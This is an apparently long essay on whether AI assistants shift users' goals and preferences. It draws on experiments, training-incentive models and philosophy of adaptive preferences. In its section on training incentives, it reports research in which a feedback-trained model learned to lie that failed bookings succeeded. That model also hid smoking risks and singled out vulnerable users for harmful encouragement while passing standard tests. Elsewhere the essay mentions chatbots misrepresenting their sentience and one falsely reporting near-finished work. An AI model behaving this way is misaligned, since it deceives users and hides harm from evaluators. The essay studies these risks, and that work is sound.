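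The AI's goals scored higher on the usual standards for goal-setting, such as being specific, measurable and tied to a date. They averaged 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. But people were less committed to the AI's goals and agreed less that a goal "reflects what I truly want", with an average of 4.92 out of 7 for the AI's goals and 6.30 for their own.

Two weeks later, 332 of the participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. Those who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately. How strongly people felt the goals were theirs accounted for about a third of the difference in action.

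That feeling of ownership hardly changed in the AI group, averaging 4.19 out of 7 at the start and 4.23 two weeks later. If people readily absorbed goals from an assistant, it should have risen. The loss of ownership over AI-written goals was greatest among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who Chi and colleagues think are the most likely to ask for such help.

Some of the difference in action may arise because people who write their own goals can pick things they are already doing. The researchers excluded only people who had already made New Year's resolutions. Participants also reported their own actions, and no one independently checked those reports. The AI group could not edit or reject the goals, which ordinary users can do.

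Ines may have been more likely to adopt the assistant's idea than the participants in this experiment, because nobody presented the essay's opening to her as a new goal. She knew that the assistant had written the essay, but when she asked for the same opening two months later, she put the request in her own words. Chi and colleagues leave open whether people feel more ownership of goals they develop with an AI.

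Help with forming a goal may also do less than its designers hope. Chi and colleagues describe two experiments by Schimpf and colleagues. In one, a chatbot helped people write better goals but didn't make them more committed to those goals. In the other, people with an AI career coach made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but no more than people who answered similar questions in writing.

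### What changed, and for how long

These experiments differ both in what they measured and in how long they waited after people had used the AI.

| Experiment | What it measured | Time with AI | Wait before the last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Choices | One chat per decision | None |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions | One short essay | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Up to 10 minutes | One task |
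| Akbulut and colleagues | Views of AI and comfort with seeking advice | 5 days | None |
| Shi and colleagues, with OpenAI | Preferred listener | 28 days | None planned |
| Chi and colleagues | Commitment to goals and action on them | One session | 2 weeks |

The month-long study shows that a preference can shift during a month of use, but not that the shift will last another month after the conversations stop. Only Chi and colleagues planned a delay of more than a few minutes or hours, and people in their experiment were still reluctant to adopt the AI's goals after it.

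Few of the changes were clearly changes in goals. People may really prefer an AI listener, but only because they have a new belief about how to reach an old goal. In the short experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to an AI came to think it was more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who always wanted comfort and finds that a chatbot provides it has changed only where they look for it. Opinions about standardised tests are not goals either, although someone who changed their mind about the tests might later campaign for them.

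Values are closer to goals, and in the one experiment that measured them again after a delay, the change had disappeared. People's general wishes about AI can also stay stable for much longer. Most PRISM participants still agreed with what they had written two years earlier. Neither result rules out a lasting change in something as specific as how Ines wants to present her work.

None of these studies followed people who started with their own goal, spent months accepting something slightly different, and then had to choose without the assistant. For most of the effects on opinions and choices, researchers have not yet checked whether they fade.

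## Working out who moved

An observer who plans ahead can estimate how much of a rise in agreement came from the model and how much from the person. Before Ines starts using the assistant, the observer asks her to choose one opening from each of a hundred pairs. The observer also saves a copy of the model, along with its instructions and anything the software has stored about her. Six months later, Ines chooses from the same pairs again, and the observer saves a second copy. The observer then uses each copy to predict both sets of choices.

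The figures below are invented. They show how often each copy predicts the opening that Ines picked.

| | Her old choices | Her new choices |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 75% |
| New model | 64% | 80% |

Agreement has risen 20 points, from 60% to 80%. The new model predicts her old choices 4 points better than the old model does, so it has learned a little about what she wanted at the start. But the old model predicts her new choices 15 points better than her old ones. Since the old model has not changed, her choices must have moved towards its predictions.

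The exact split depends on which change comes first. Updating the model first adds 4 points, and then updating Ines's choices adds 16. In the other order, updating her choices adds 15 and updating the model adds 5. Averaging the two orders attributes 4.5 of the 20 points to the model and 15.5 to Ines.

This average can leave out important information when the two orders disagree. Suppose the old model had matched only 60% of her new choices and the new model only 60% of her old ones. The average would give each side 10 points, although neither change would have raised agreement without the other. Ines and the assistant might have worked out a new kind of essay together, or she might have changed her mind after talking to a colleague and the assistant then learned her new taste. The observer should therefore report all four figures as well as the split.

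### Removing ordinary change

The 15.5 points measure how far Ines moved towards the model, but not why. Applicants learn the conventions of grant writing with practice, and the model had already learned them from its training text, so some of her movement might have happened without the assistant.

Researchers could estimate how much the assistant shifts people's goals by randomly assigning a few hundred applicants to work with or without it for six months. People in the second group have no new personalised model, so the fair comparison uses the old model for both groups. Suppose the old model's agreement rises from 60% to 75% among people with the assistant, and from 60% to 66% among people without it. Then 6 of the 15 points are ordinary change, and the assistant caused the other 9.

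Those 9 points are an average, so Ines might have moved the full 15 points without the assistant. No study could rule that out, because nobody can observe her both with and without the assistant over the same six months. The estimate will be too low if people in the second group use another assistant at home, or learn from essays that an assistant wrote for their colleagues.

Models can struggle to follow ordinary changes in a person's preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) records how 160 people's preferences changed over 13 weeks around planned life events. It also tests 25 models on months of artificially generated conversation in which such events change what a user wants. All 25 chose the user's outdated preference more often than if their errors had been random. If Ines's assistant lagged behind her in this way, the new model would do badly on her new choices, and agreement might fall even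 though the model had learned a good deal about what she used to want.

### What can still mislead

Agreement can rise just because a person answers more carefully. Suppose Ines has a settled view on every pair, and the model's predictions match 75% of those views. At first she picks the wrong opening by mistake 20% of the time, so agreement is 65% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). With practice her mistakes fall to 10%, and agreement rises to 70%, although neither her views nor the model's predictions have changed. The observer can detect this by asking each question twice on both occasions. Her two answers would match 68% of the time on the first occasion and 82% on the second.

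Self-selection is a problem when people choose whether to use the assistant, since those who like its style are more likely to start. Random assignment solves this at the start of a study, but some people later drop out. If everyone who dislikes the drafts stops using the assistant, the remaining group will resemble the model more than the original group did, even if none of its members has changed. Researchers should try to collect final choices from the people who stopped as well.

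If the assistant wrote all the openings, they might leave out the failed experiment, and then Ines's answers wouldn't show if she lost interest in it. It would be safer for people to write many of the openings before the study begins.

Small changes to a question can affect the answer. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with versions meant to encourage particular ways of judging the paths. The new wording significantly shifted people's choices, but not towards the intended way of judging. An observer who reworded Ines's questions between the two occasions could therefore cause a shift in the answers and misjudge its direction.

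### Why training can favour moving the person

A system that learns from a person's approval can earn more of it by doing better work or by making the person easier to please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, make the same point about software that recommends news. If developers score it on how well it predicts clicks, its score rises when it predicts better or when its users become more predictable. Nobody has to design the second effect, because training makes whatever raised the score more likely unless something in the training method prevents it.

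Like the cooperative game described earlier, most alignment methods assume that a person's reward function stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it change. In the paper's model, each action can alter the world and the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. That state of mind determines how the person would score any action, so the same action can score well at one time and badly at another.

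In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Doing nothing always scores zero. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him yields a higher total than doing nothing from the third exposure onwards.

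Ines's case works the same way with less extreme numbers. Suppose each session of slow collaboration on an essay is worth 5 to her. A generic draft is worth 3 by her initial values, but one session of generic drafting changes her values so that each later draft is worth 8. Over ten sessions, collaboration totals 50 and drafts total 75 (3 + 9 × 8), but by her initial values the drafts are worth only 30.

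A system trained to maximise the total of the scores she gives at the time would therefore write drafts, and her ratings would seem to show that it was right. But the result depends on how many sessions the total covers, since collaboration scores higher over one session (5 to 3) and drafts score higher over two (11 to 10).

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning over short periods doesn't always prevent influence. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a recommender that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

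### Choosing which values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give such a system. The table applies them to Ines. It assumes that collaboration doesn't change her values and that they would have stayed the same without the assistant. It also assumes that, by either set of values, collaboration is worth 5 a session and working alone is worth 4.

| Objective | What counts | Ten collaborations | Ten drafts | Main weakness |
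|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her values in each session | 50 | 75 | Rewards changing her |
| Final reward | The values she ends with | 50 | 80 | Ignores what she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The values she starts with | 50 | 30 | Can lock her into old values |
| Natural shifts | The values she would have had without the assistant | 50 | 30 | Can't help her improve on those values |
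| Constrained real-time | Her current values, if the assistant leaves their course alone | 50 | Forbidden | May leave the assistant little to do |
| Myopic | Her current values, for the next session only | 5 at first | 3 at first | Misses later costs |
| Privileged | Values the developer considers correct | Depends | Depends | Somebody has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could have | Allowed | Forbidden | Often allows only inaction |

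Existing training methods most resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning resemble real-time reward, because they add up clicks as people make them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons simplify how the methods work.

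Scoring a system by a person's first values can also go wrong, though it seems safer. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his values, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and pull him back if he started to lose interest in them. Scoring by first values also doesn't guarantee that the person will keep those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant encourages a man to become a poet because that is his greatest ambition, and he then finds that he hates being one.

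ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, requires the assistant's plan to be at least as good as having no assistant by each of the person's possible values. Among the plans that meet this requirement, it rules out any plan if another is better by some of those values and no worse by the rest. Ten drafts fail the first requirement because they are worth 30 by Ines's first values, while working alone is worth 40. Five drafts and five collaborations pass because they are worth 40 by those values and more by her changed ones. The rule therefore ensures that Ines is no worse off with the assistant than without it by either set of values, but it doesn't stop the assistant from changing them.

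When a person's possible values conflict strongly, doing nothing may be the only plan acceptable under all of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they considered either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and assume that the system knows exactly how people's values change, so they show that an incentive to influence people can exist, but not how strong it is in real products.

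### Experiments on the incentive

An incentive changes a program's behavior only if the program learns to exploit it during training. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple prediction task in which making a worse prediction now made later predictions easier. Ordinary learning programs almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the worse prediction, even though they were scored the same way as before.

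A similar effect appeared in a simulated news service. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The simulation guaranteed some change, because seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in it. But the experiment showed that changing the training method can increase the drift.

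To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues kept moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that a program that changed an environment did not benefit from the change. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. It would also be hard to use for Ines, since a personal assistant is supposed to stay with the same person.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the incentive in language models by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking failed and users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure about a harmful action, such as smoking for the first time, it learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead.

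The researchers then made only some users vulnerable. In simulated therapy conversations, even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave it to them. It behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent this, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to talking users out of their trips. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if developers train separate weights for each user, because the model could then learn to exploit that person's weaknesses.

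These results are about approval more than goals. A user who believes a false report of a booking still wants the trip. The smoking example comes closer to showing a change in goals, since the model changed what simulated users decided to do, but the researchers had programmed those users to enjoy the harmful action and give better ratings afterwards. Real people may be harder to influence, or may notice. Kirk and colleagues also warn that small biases can build up when models respond to other models without human correction. They mention conversations between two copies of Claude that turned mystical within tens of turns.

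More recent work suggests what a reward for engagement might encourage. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These messages may not have prolonged the conversations, because people who were already absorbed may have prompted them. But a developer who trained a model to keep people talking could still end up reinforcing such messages.

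Commercial pressure points in the same direction. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for people's wellbeing, notes that companies reward quick, pleasant interactions and rarely measure longer-term outcomes. Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3 also suggest that training can teach a model to please its grader. None of these researchers trained a model on real people's feedback for months and then measured whether those people's goals had changed.

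### Retraining on choices the model influenced

The problem can grow when developers retrain a model on the choices it has influenced. Ines accepts problem-first essays because the assistant offers little else. The developer then trains the next version on her acceptances, and that version offers even less variety. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that affect what they predict, calls this an individual feedback loop, in which a system's decision changes a person and the system is then trained on data about the changed person.

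Small preferences can have large effects in such a loop. If people keep problem-first essays one and a half times as often as the other kind, and each new version of the assistant copies the proportions they kept, the odds of a problem-first essay go from even to about 58 to 1 in ten rounds, even if nobody's taste changes.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added changing tastes to the loop. In their model, simulated users pick from the system's outputs, the system trains on these picks, and the users' tastes then shift towards its new outputs. Wei and colleagues proved that when the system trains only on these picks, any option with a large enough initial lead in both the outputs and the users' tastes will take over completely.

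One experiment used an image generator that initially produced ten kinds of picture in roughly equal numbers. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds of training. Cats came to dominate instead when the users initially preferred cats. All ten kinds stayed close to equal under either initial preference when 90% of the training data in each round came from a fixed set of real pictures.

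The model accounted for most of the movement in this experiment. In each round, the users' new taste was 99% their old taste and 1% the system's average output, so over 20 rounds their taste could move at most 18% of the way toward that output. A crossed comparison would show that very little of the rise in agreement came from the users. The proof that real data leads to a single stable outcome doesn't apply to this experiment, because with these settings it would require less than a ten-billionth of the training data to come from the system. The stability at 10% is therefore an experimental result.

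Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about such loops. Suppose Ines's own liking for a kind of essay is 2, but the assistant shows her more of what it expects her to like, which raises her rating by half of its current prediction. If it first predicts 0, she rates the essays 2. It retrains and predicts 2, so she next rates them 3, then 3.5, and her ratings approach 4. Someone who saw only the final ratings would think her own liking was about 4 rather than 2.

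Two rounds of retraining are enough to separate her own liking from the assistant's influence. The prediction rose by 2 in the first round and by 1 in the second, so the influence has a strength of 1/2. Subtracting half of the earlier prediction from any rating leaves her own liking, which is 2. If the influence had a strength of 1 or more, the ratings would keep growing. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on high predictions stops this growth, however strong the influence is, and that the predictions then settle in proportion to the person's own liking.

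That proportion holds only if the assistant influences Ines's liking for every kind of essay equally. Suppose her own liking is 3 for essays about the failed experiment, where the influence has a strength of 0.2, and 2 for problem-first essays, where it has a strength of 0.6. Without a penalty, her ratings settle at 3.75 and 5, which reverses her own ranking. Hardt's method can still recover the 3 and the 2 by treating each kind separately, as long as her own liking and the strength of the influence stay constant.

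A lasting preference shift breaks that condition. Hardt assumes that the model can't influence part of what people want, while in Wei and colleagues' model all of a user's taste can change. Hardt's account fits Ines better if she would return to her old ranking whenever the assistant stopped promoting problem-first essays. If her own taste has changed, the observer can't recover her original taste from two rounds of retraining and needs the choices she made at the start.

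Retraining can go wrong without any effect on people. The reward model is the part of the training software that predicts human ratings, and developers may retrain it on responses from the model it is helping to train. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that the trained model can then exploit the reward model's mistakes and produce data that reinforce them. Standard training doesn't account for the model's influence on the next reward model. In small simulations and with Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers prevented this problem by including that influence in training and penalising it. So keeping an incentive to influence out of the training objective may not be enough to stop harmful influence.

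Some evidence of a loop between models and people comes from outside simulations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models and presents them as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. But a new model can also attract different users or change what people use it for, so the timing alone doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

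### Limits, baselines and longer studies

One remedy is to limit how far an assistant may shift a person's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes comparing the preferences a person is expected to have when using the assistant with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal help or a human tutor. The distance between the two must stay below one limit at each step, and the sum of these distances over time must stay below another.

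Kanwal and Tran intend the limit for each step to control how fast preferences change, but as written it controls how far preferences are from the baseline. Suppose the limit is 2. An assistant that shifts Ines by 0.5 per session breaks it in the fifth session, when she is 2.5 from the baseline, but one that shifts her by 2 in one evening and then leaves her there doesn't. To control speed, the rule would have to limit how much the assistant shifts her from one session to the next.

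The sum has a different problem, because it counts the same shift again in every session. The second assistant would reach the limit of 20 after ten sessions and exceed it in the eleventh, even though Ines had not changed since the first evening. The rule also compares average preferences, so an assistant that was equally likely to push her in either of two opposite directions might appear to have no influence.

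These faults look fixable, but applying any such rule requires measuring preferences that nobody can observe directly and estimating what they would have been without the assistant. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits, the measure of distance or the baseline, and nobody has tested the proposal.

A saved baseline is more practical. An observer who uses the same questions throughout can keep just the old model's predictions, which is useful because companies withdraw old models and rarely let users copy them. But the baseline is only for measuring change, because an assistant that treated Ines's first choices as permanent instructions would be following the initial-reward objective and could lock her into them.

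Longer studies would show whether such shifts last and how large they usually are. *Long-term Measurements* recommends treating a model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people over weeks or months with established questionnaires. It notes that participants drop out, that volunteers differ from other users, and that people may behave differently when they know their conversations are being recorded. Using software to estimate people's attitudes from their messages would be less intrusive, but the paper considers such estimates weak approximations at best. In Ines's case, the software could also mistake a change in how she words her requests for a change in what she wants.

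A limit on influence can also block changes that a person would welcome. If Ines asks the assistant to teach her to write more clearly and comes to prefer plainer essays, a strict limit might stop the lessons just as they start to work. Using a human tutor as the baseline would allow more change, but then the choice of baseline would largely determine which changes are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

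Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the reward for changing people, because a reward for keeping them the same would also discourage good arguments. The limit could also serve as a warning. Once Ines's choices had moved past it, the software would show her the old ones and ask whether to follow those or the new ones. She would answer with her new preferences, so her reply could not settle whether the assistant should have changed them.

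## Judging whether a change in someone's goals is acceptable

People often change their goals to fit their means. A runner with a bad knee takes up swimming and comes to love it, and someone who can't afford a garden stops wanting one. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes the typical case as one where people scale back their desires to what is probable or at least possible, and few philosophers dismiss all such preferences. So evidence that an assistant shifted someone's goals, even by a lot, doesn't show that anything went wrong.

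Suppose Ines once wanted her writing to sound like nobody else's. After two years of having an assistant write her drafts, she no longer cares about that, and a careful study has shown that the assistant caused the change. Omar, a school librarian, had never thought about programming until an assistant helped him make a small program that suggests books to reluctant readers. He now spends his evenings planning a bigger one, and the assistant caused that change too. Both people's goals changed a lot because an assistant made something easy, and both say they are happy about it. A numerical limit on preference shifts would treat them alike, but many people would worry about Ines and be pleased for Omar. Philosophers disagree about what could justify this difference.

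### Whether the change happened behind the person's back

In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If a society aims only to satisfy people's wants, it loses nothing by keeping the grapes from the fox, who no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

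Elster objects to how adaptive preferences form. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, people adapt unconsciously, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, and Elster's account doesn't refer to whether they end up worse off. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people recognise the limits on their options and deliberately shape their wants to fit.

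If Ines decided that she would rather spend her evenings in the lab than on her sentences, she planned her character. If she drifted into thinking that a distinctive style is just vanity, because writing in one had become a chore compared with accepting a draft, she is more like the fox. Unlike the fox, though, she can still have what she gave up if she spends an evening working on it. Omar's new goal isn't a case of sour grapes, because he gained an option. His earlier lack of interest might have been, if he had thought programming was dull because he assumed he could never do it.

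It is hard to say what separates the fox from the planner in Elster's account. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three answers in Elster's work and rejects them all. Elster calls the fox's change purely causal, but planning has causes too. He says the change happens unconsciously, but people form most preferences that way, including the desire for food when they are hungry. He also says that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas the planner is guided by preferences about which preferences to have. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes but also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. It is far from clear that suppressing her reluctance would make her more autonomous.

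Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, in which the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox can't easily keep believing the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Someone who deliberately changes her own preferences knows why she changed and still holds the new preference.

This suggests telling Ines how her preference formed and seeing whether she keeps it. But she might keep it because she doesn't believe the explanation, like the people in the autocomplete experiments who denied that the assistant had influenced them.

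### Whether the person's life has become smaller

Other critics of adaptive preferences care more about how the person's life has turned out. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen, an economist, argues that this person's satisfaction does not mean he is doing well. He also points out that people can be happy without something and still value it. If Ines said that she still values having a voice but has learned to do without one, her satisfaction with the drafts would be poor evidence that her values had changed.

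In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes real cases from India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought of abuse as part of women's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and she didn't protest because she thought nothing could change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they began demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

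Nussbaum herself raises the objection that her view is paternalistic, asking who feminists are to tell real women what is good for them. She replies in part that governments should secure people's capabilities, or their ability to do certain things, but leave them free not to do those things. She adds that tradition and intimidation can weaken even people's desire for liberty, so refusing to question existing preferences may be bad for democracy. She also uses the women's own judgement as supporting evidence, since the villagers were happy with the improvements and would not choose to go back.

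This reply is strongest for things like food and safety, which almost anyone would want after trying life with and without them. It is weaker for a personal voice in a grant essay, because an observer who said Ines's life was smaller without one might only be expressing a taste in prose.

An observer thinking in terms of capability can ask a more modest question, whether Ines could still write in her own voice if she wanted to. If she could, she has lost little, but if she has forgotten how after two years, she has lost an option as well as a desire, and may not know it. Omar can do something he couldn't do before, although he may lose that ability if the company raises its prices or withdraws the assistant.

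### Simple values that a system supplies

Value capture, a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, might describe Ines better, since she isn't deprived and may not be deceiving herself. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen tells of a relative's long-planned European holiday with two friends, who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough to their Fitbit step counts.

In value capture, a person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. They encounter a simplified version of those values, often a number, in their surroundings. That version then dominates their reasoning in that area of life, without the person adapting it to their own circumstances. Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants often had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, because different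 schools had different missions. After the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to care directly about a school's rank, according to the sociologists whose research Nguyen uses.

People can use a number without being captured by it. Someone might count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel any better, and stop if they don't. But people can also be captured without noticing any change in their values. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as they always did but judge particular cases by the simpler standard. A survey of Ines's values would miss this, because she might still say that she wants a voice of her own while judging each draft only by how smoothly it reads.

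Nguyen thinks the problem remains even when people consent. Many people buy a Fitbit hoping they will start caring about the score and walk more. They may be right to, since he accepts that the benefits sometimes outweigh the drawback, which is that a ready-made value may not suit the person. People usually find out what suits them by pursuing something, noticing whether it absorbs or bores them, and adjusting. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder rock faces, and much happier once he started looking for elegant climbs and trying to move gracefully. Someone who takes a value exactly as given doesn't make this kind of adjustment.

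Getting a value from outside doesn't make it objectionable, since everyone gets values from family, friends and culture. Nguyen accepts this and says it defeated an earlier version of his argument, which relied on autonomy. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) go further and treat preferences as arising through a person's relationships, including those with technology. If they are right, the fact that software prompted Omar's interest in programming doesn't make that interest any less his own.

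For Nguyen, it matters what Omar does with the interest next. A friend once taught Nguyen to appreciate jazz, and over the years he found his own reasons to love it. If Omar discovers that he likes making small tools for children he knows, he has shaped the goal to fit himself. If he starts adding whatever features will raise his download count, he may have let the count replace his own reasons for making tools.

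Nguyen's account fits writing assistants less well than it fits rankings, because it relies on institutional measures being rigid. Those measures have to stay the same for everyone so that institutions can compare people. Ines can't change how a Fitbit counts steps, but she can ask an assistant for a different kind of sentence. The assistant's usual style captures her only if she stops asking, and an assistant that learned her own style might help her resist.

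### Learning to want something new

Judging Omar's case also requires an account of how people can change for the better when they can't yet see why the new goal is worth having. Agnes Callard gives one in *Aspiration* (2018). Her example is a student who takes a music-appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't fully explain why the music is worth loving, since that is what she hopes to learn. She acts on the reasons she can grasp now, knowing they are incomplete, and works towards better ones. Nguyen notes that, for Callard, this process must begin with a desire to become someone who values the thing.

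Omar didn't begin as an aspirant, because he only wanted to help children find books. He may have become one since, if he now studies how his programs work because he suspects there is more to appreciate. Ines didn't work towards caring less about her voice. If she had, as a writer might train herself out of showy habits, her change would look much better on this account.

A change in someone's goals can be good without aspiration, since people fall in love or discover jazz by accident. Aspiration doesn't guarantee a good change either. Someone may work sincerely for years at learning to value something that turns out to be worthless, and a company that sells it can encourage that effort.

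Asking people to approve a change before it happens can't be the whole test of whether it is acceptable, for reasons L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines having the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but they are judging as vampires. Nobody can know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would also change the preferences by which a person would judge it. Paul argues that having a first child can be like this.

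Critics reply that people can use evidence about how others fared. Paul answers that this evidence gives averages, which may not apply to a particular person, and comes from people whom the experience has already changed. She suggests that people may have to choose based partly on whether they want to discover who they would become.

Prior approval would have been a bad test for Omar, who might well have said no if someone had asked whether he wanted to spend his evenings programming. Requiring prior approval would also prevent much of education. Ines never had the chance to approve or refuse the change as a whole, because she accepted one draft at a time.

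### How users see their own changes

Real users have described changes much like these two. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. The researchers, from Google and the research firm Gemic, collected video diaries and interviewed participants for about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives.

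Lotte, a flight attendant in her mid-forties, said that AI helped her make music and become a DJ, so her case is much like Omar's. Lila's seems closer to Ines's, because she kept getting stuck revising work emails with ChatGPT and described "a bubble where I believe whatever ChatGPT produces is so much better" than her own work.

Errors did little to change people's minds. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Many participants also had worries. One caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb".

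People whose lives were unpredictable tended to report the largest gains. Angela, who was juggling several jobs and felt estranged from friends and family, called her chatbot an adviser and a "big sister". It may have helped her more than it helped people with plenty of support. But Sen was concerned about cases like hers, because someone with few alternatives may be grateful for whatever is available.

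All these gains are perceived gains. The researchers recruited people who already used a chatbot every day, so anyone who had tried one and given up was unlikely to take part. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later.

A broader American survey suggests something similar. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, found that users mainly valued AI for practical things such as finishing tasks and learning. Those who felt more able to shape a model's output also reported larger gains in capability. This doesn't show that control caused the gains, since confident people may report more of both.

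### Signs of harm in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study that looked for harm directly, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no worse off by this definition. Ines might be worse off, though, if she needs her own voice to express what she cares about.

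Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. The most common severe kind was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

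The classifiers also checked for harm that had already occurred, and detected signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the person's values in 0.018%. They detected no distorted value judgements, the category closest to Ines's case. This is weak reassurance, because the method examined one conversation at a time and her change took two years.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which people had adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, but those in which people had acted against their own values were rated well below it.

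Some people in this last category had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". They still had the values that made the message seem wrong. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly kept believing in it, so they had no reason to rate the conversation badly. However, the researchers used regret as one of the signs that an action had gone against someone's values, which partly explains the low ratings from people who regretted their messages and makes the contrast less striking.

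### Testing whether assistants support agency

Developers could also check how an assistant treats people's goals before those goals have changed. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on six kinds of behaviour, such as asking clarifying questions and encouraging learning. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 messages from invented users. Another model graded each reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

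The test of value manipulation is the most relevant to Ines. In it, an invented user must choose between an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, and a conventional one, such as money. A model does well if it helps the user act on the odd value rather than steering them towards the conventional one. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test. An assistant with the same tendency might keep suggesting that Ines give up her strange opening for something safer.

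Support for agency was low to moderate across the models, all of which are now old. Each test covers only a single reply, so it can't show whether anyone's goals would change over months of use.

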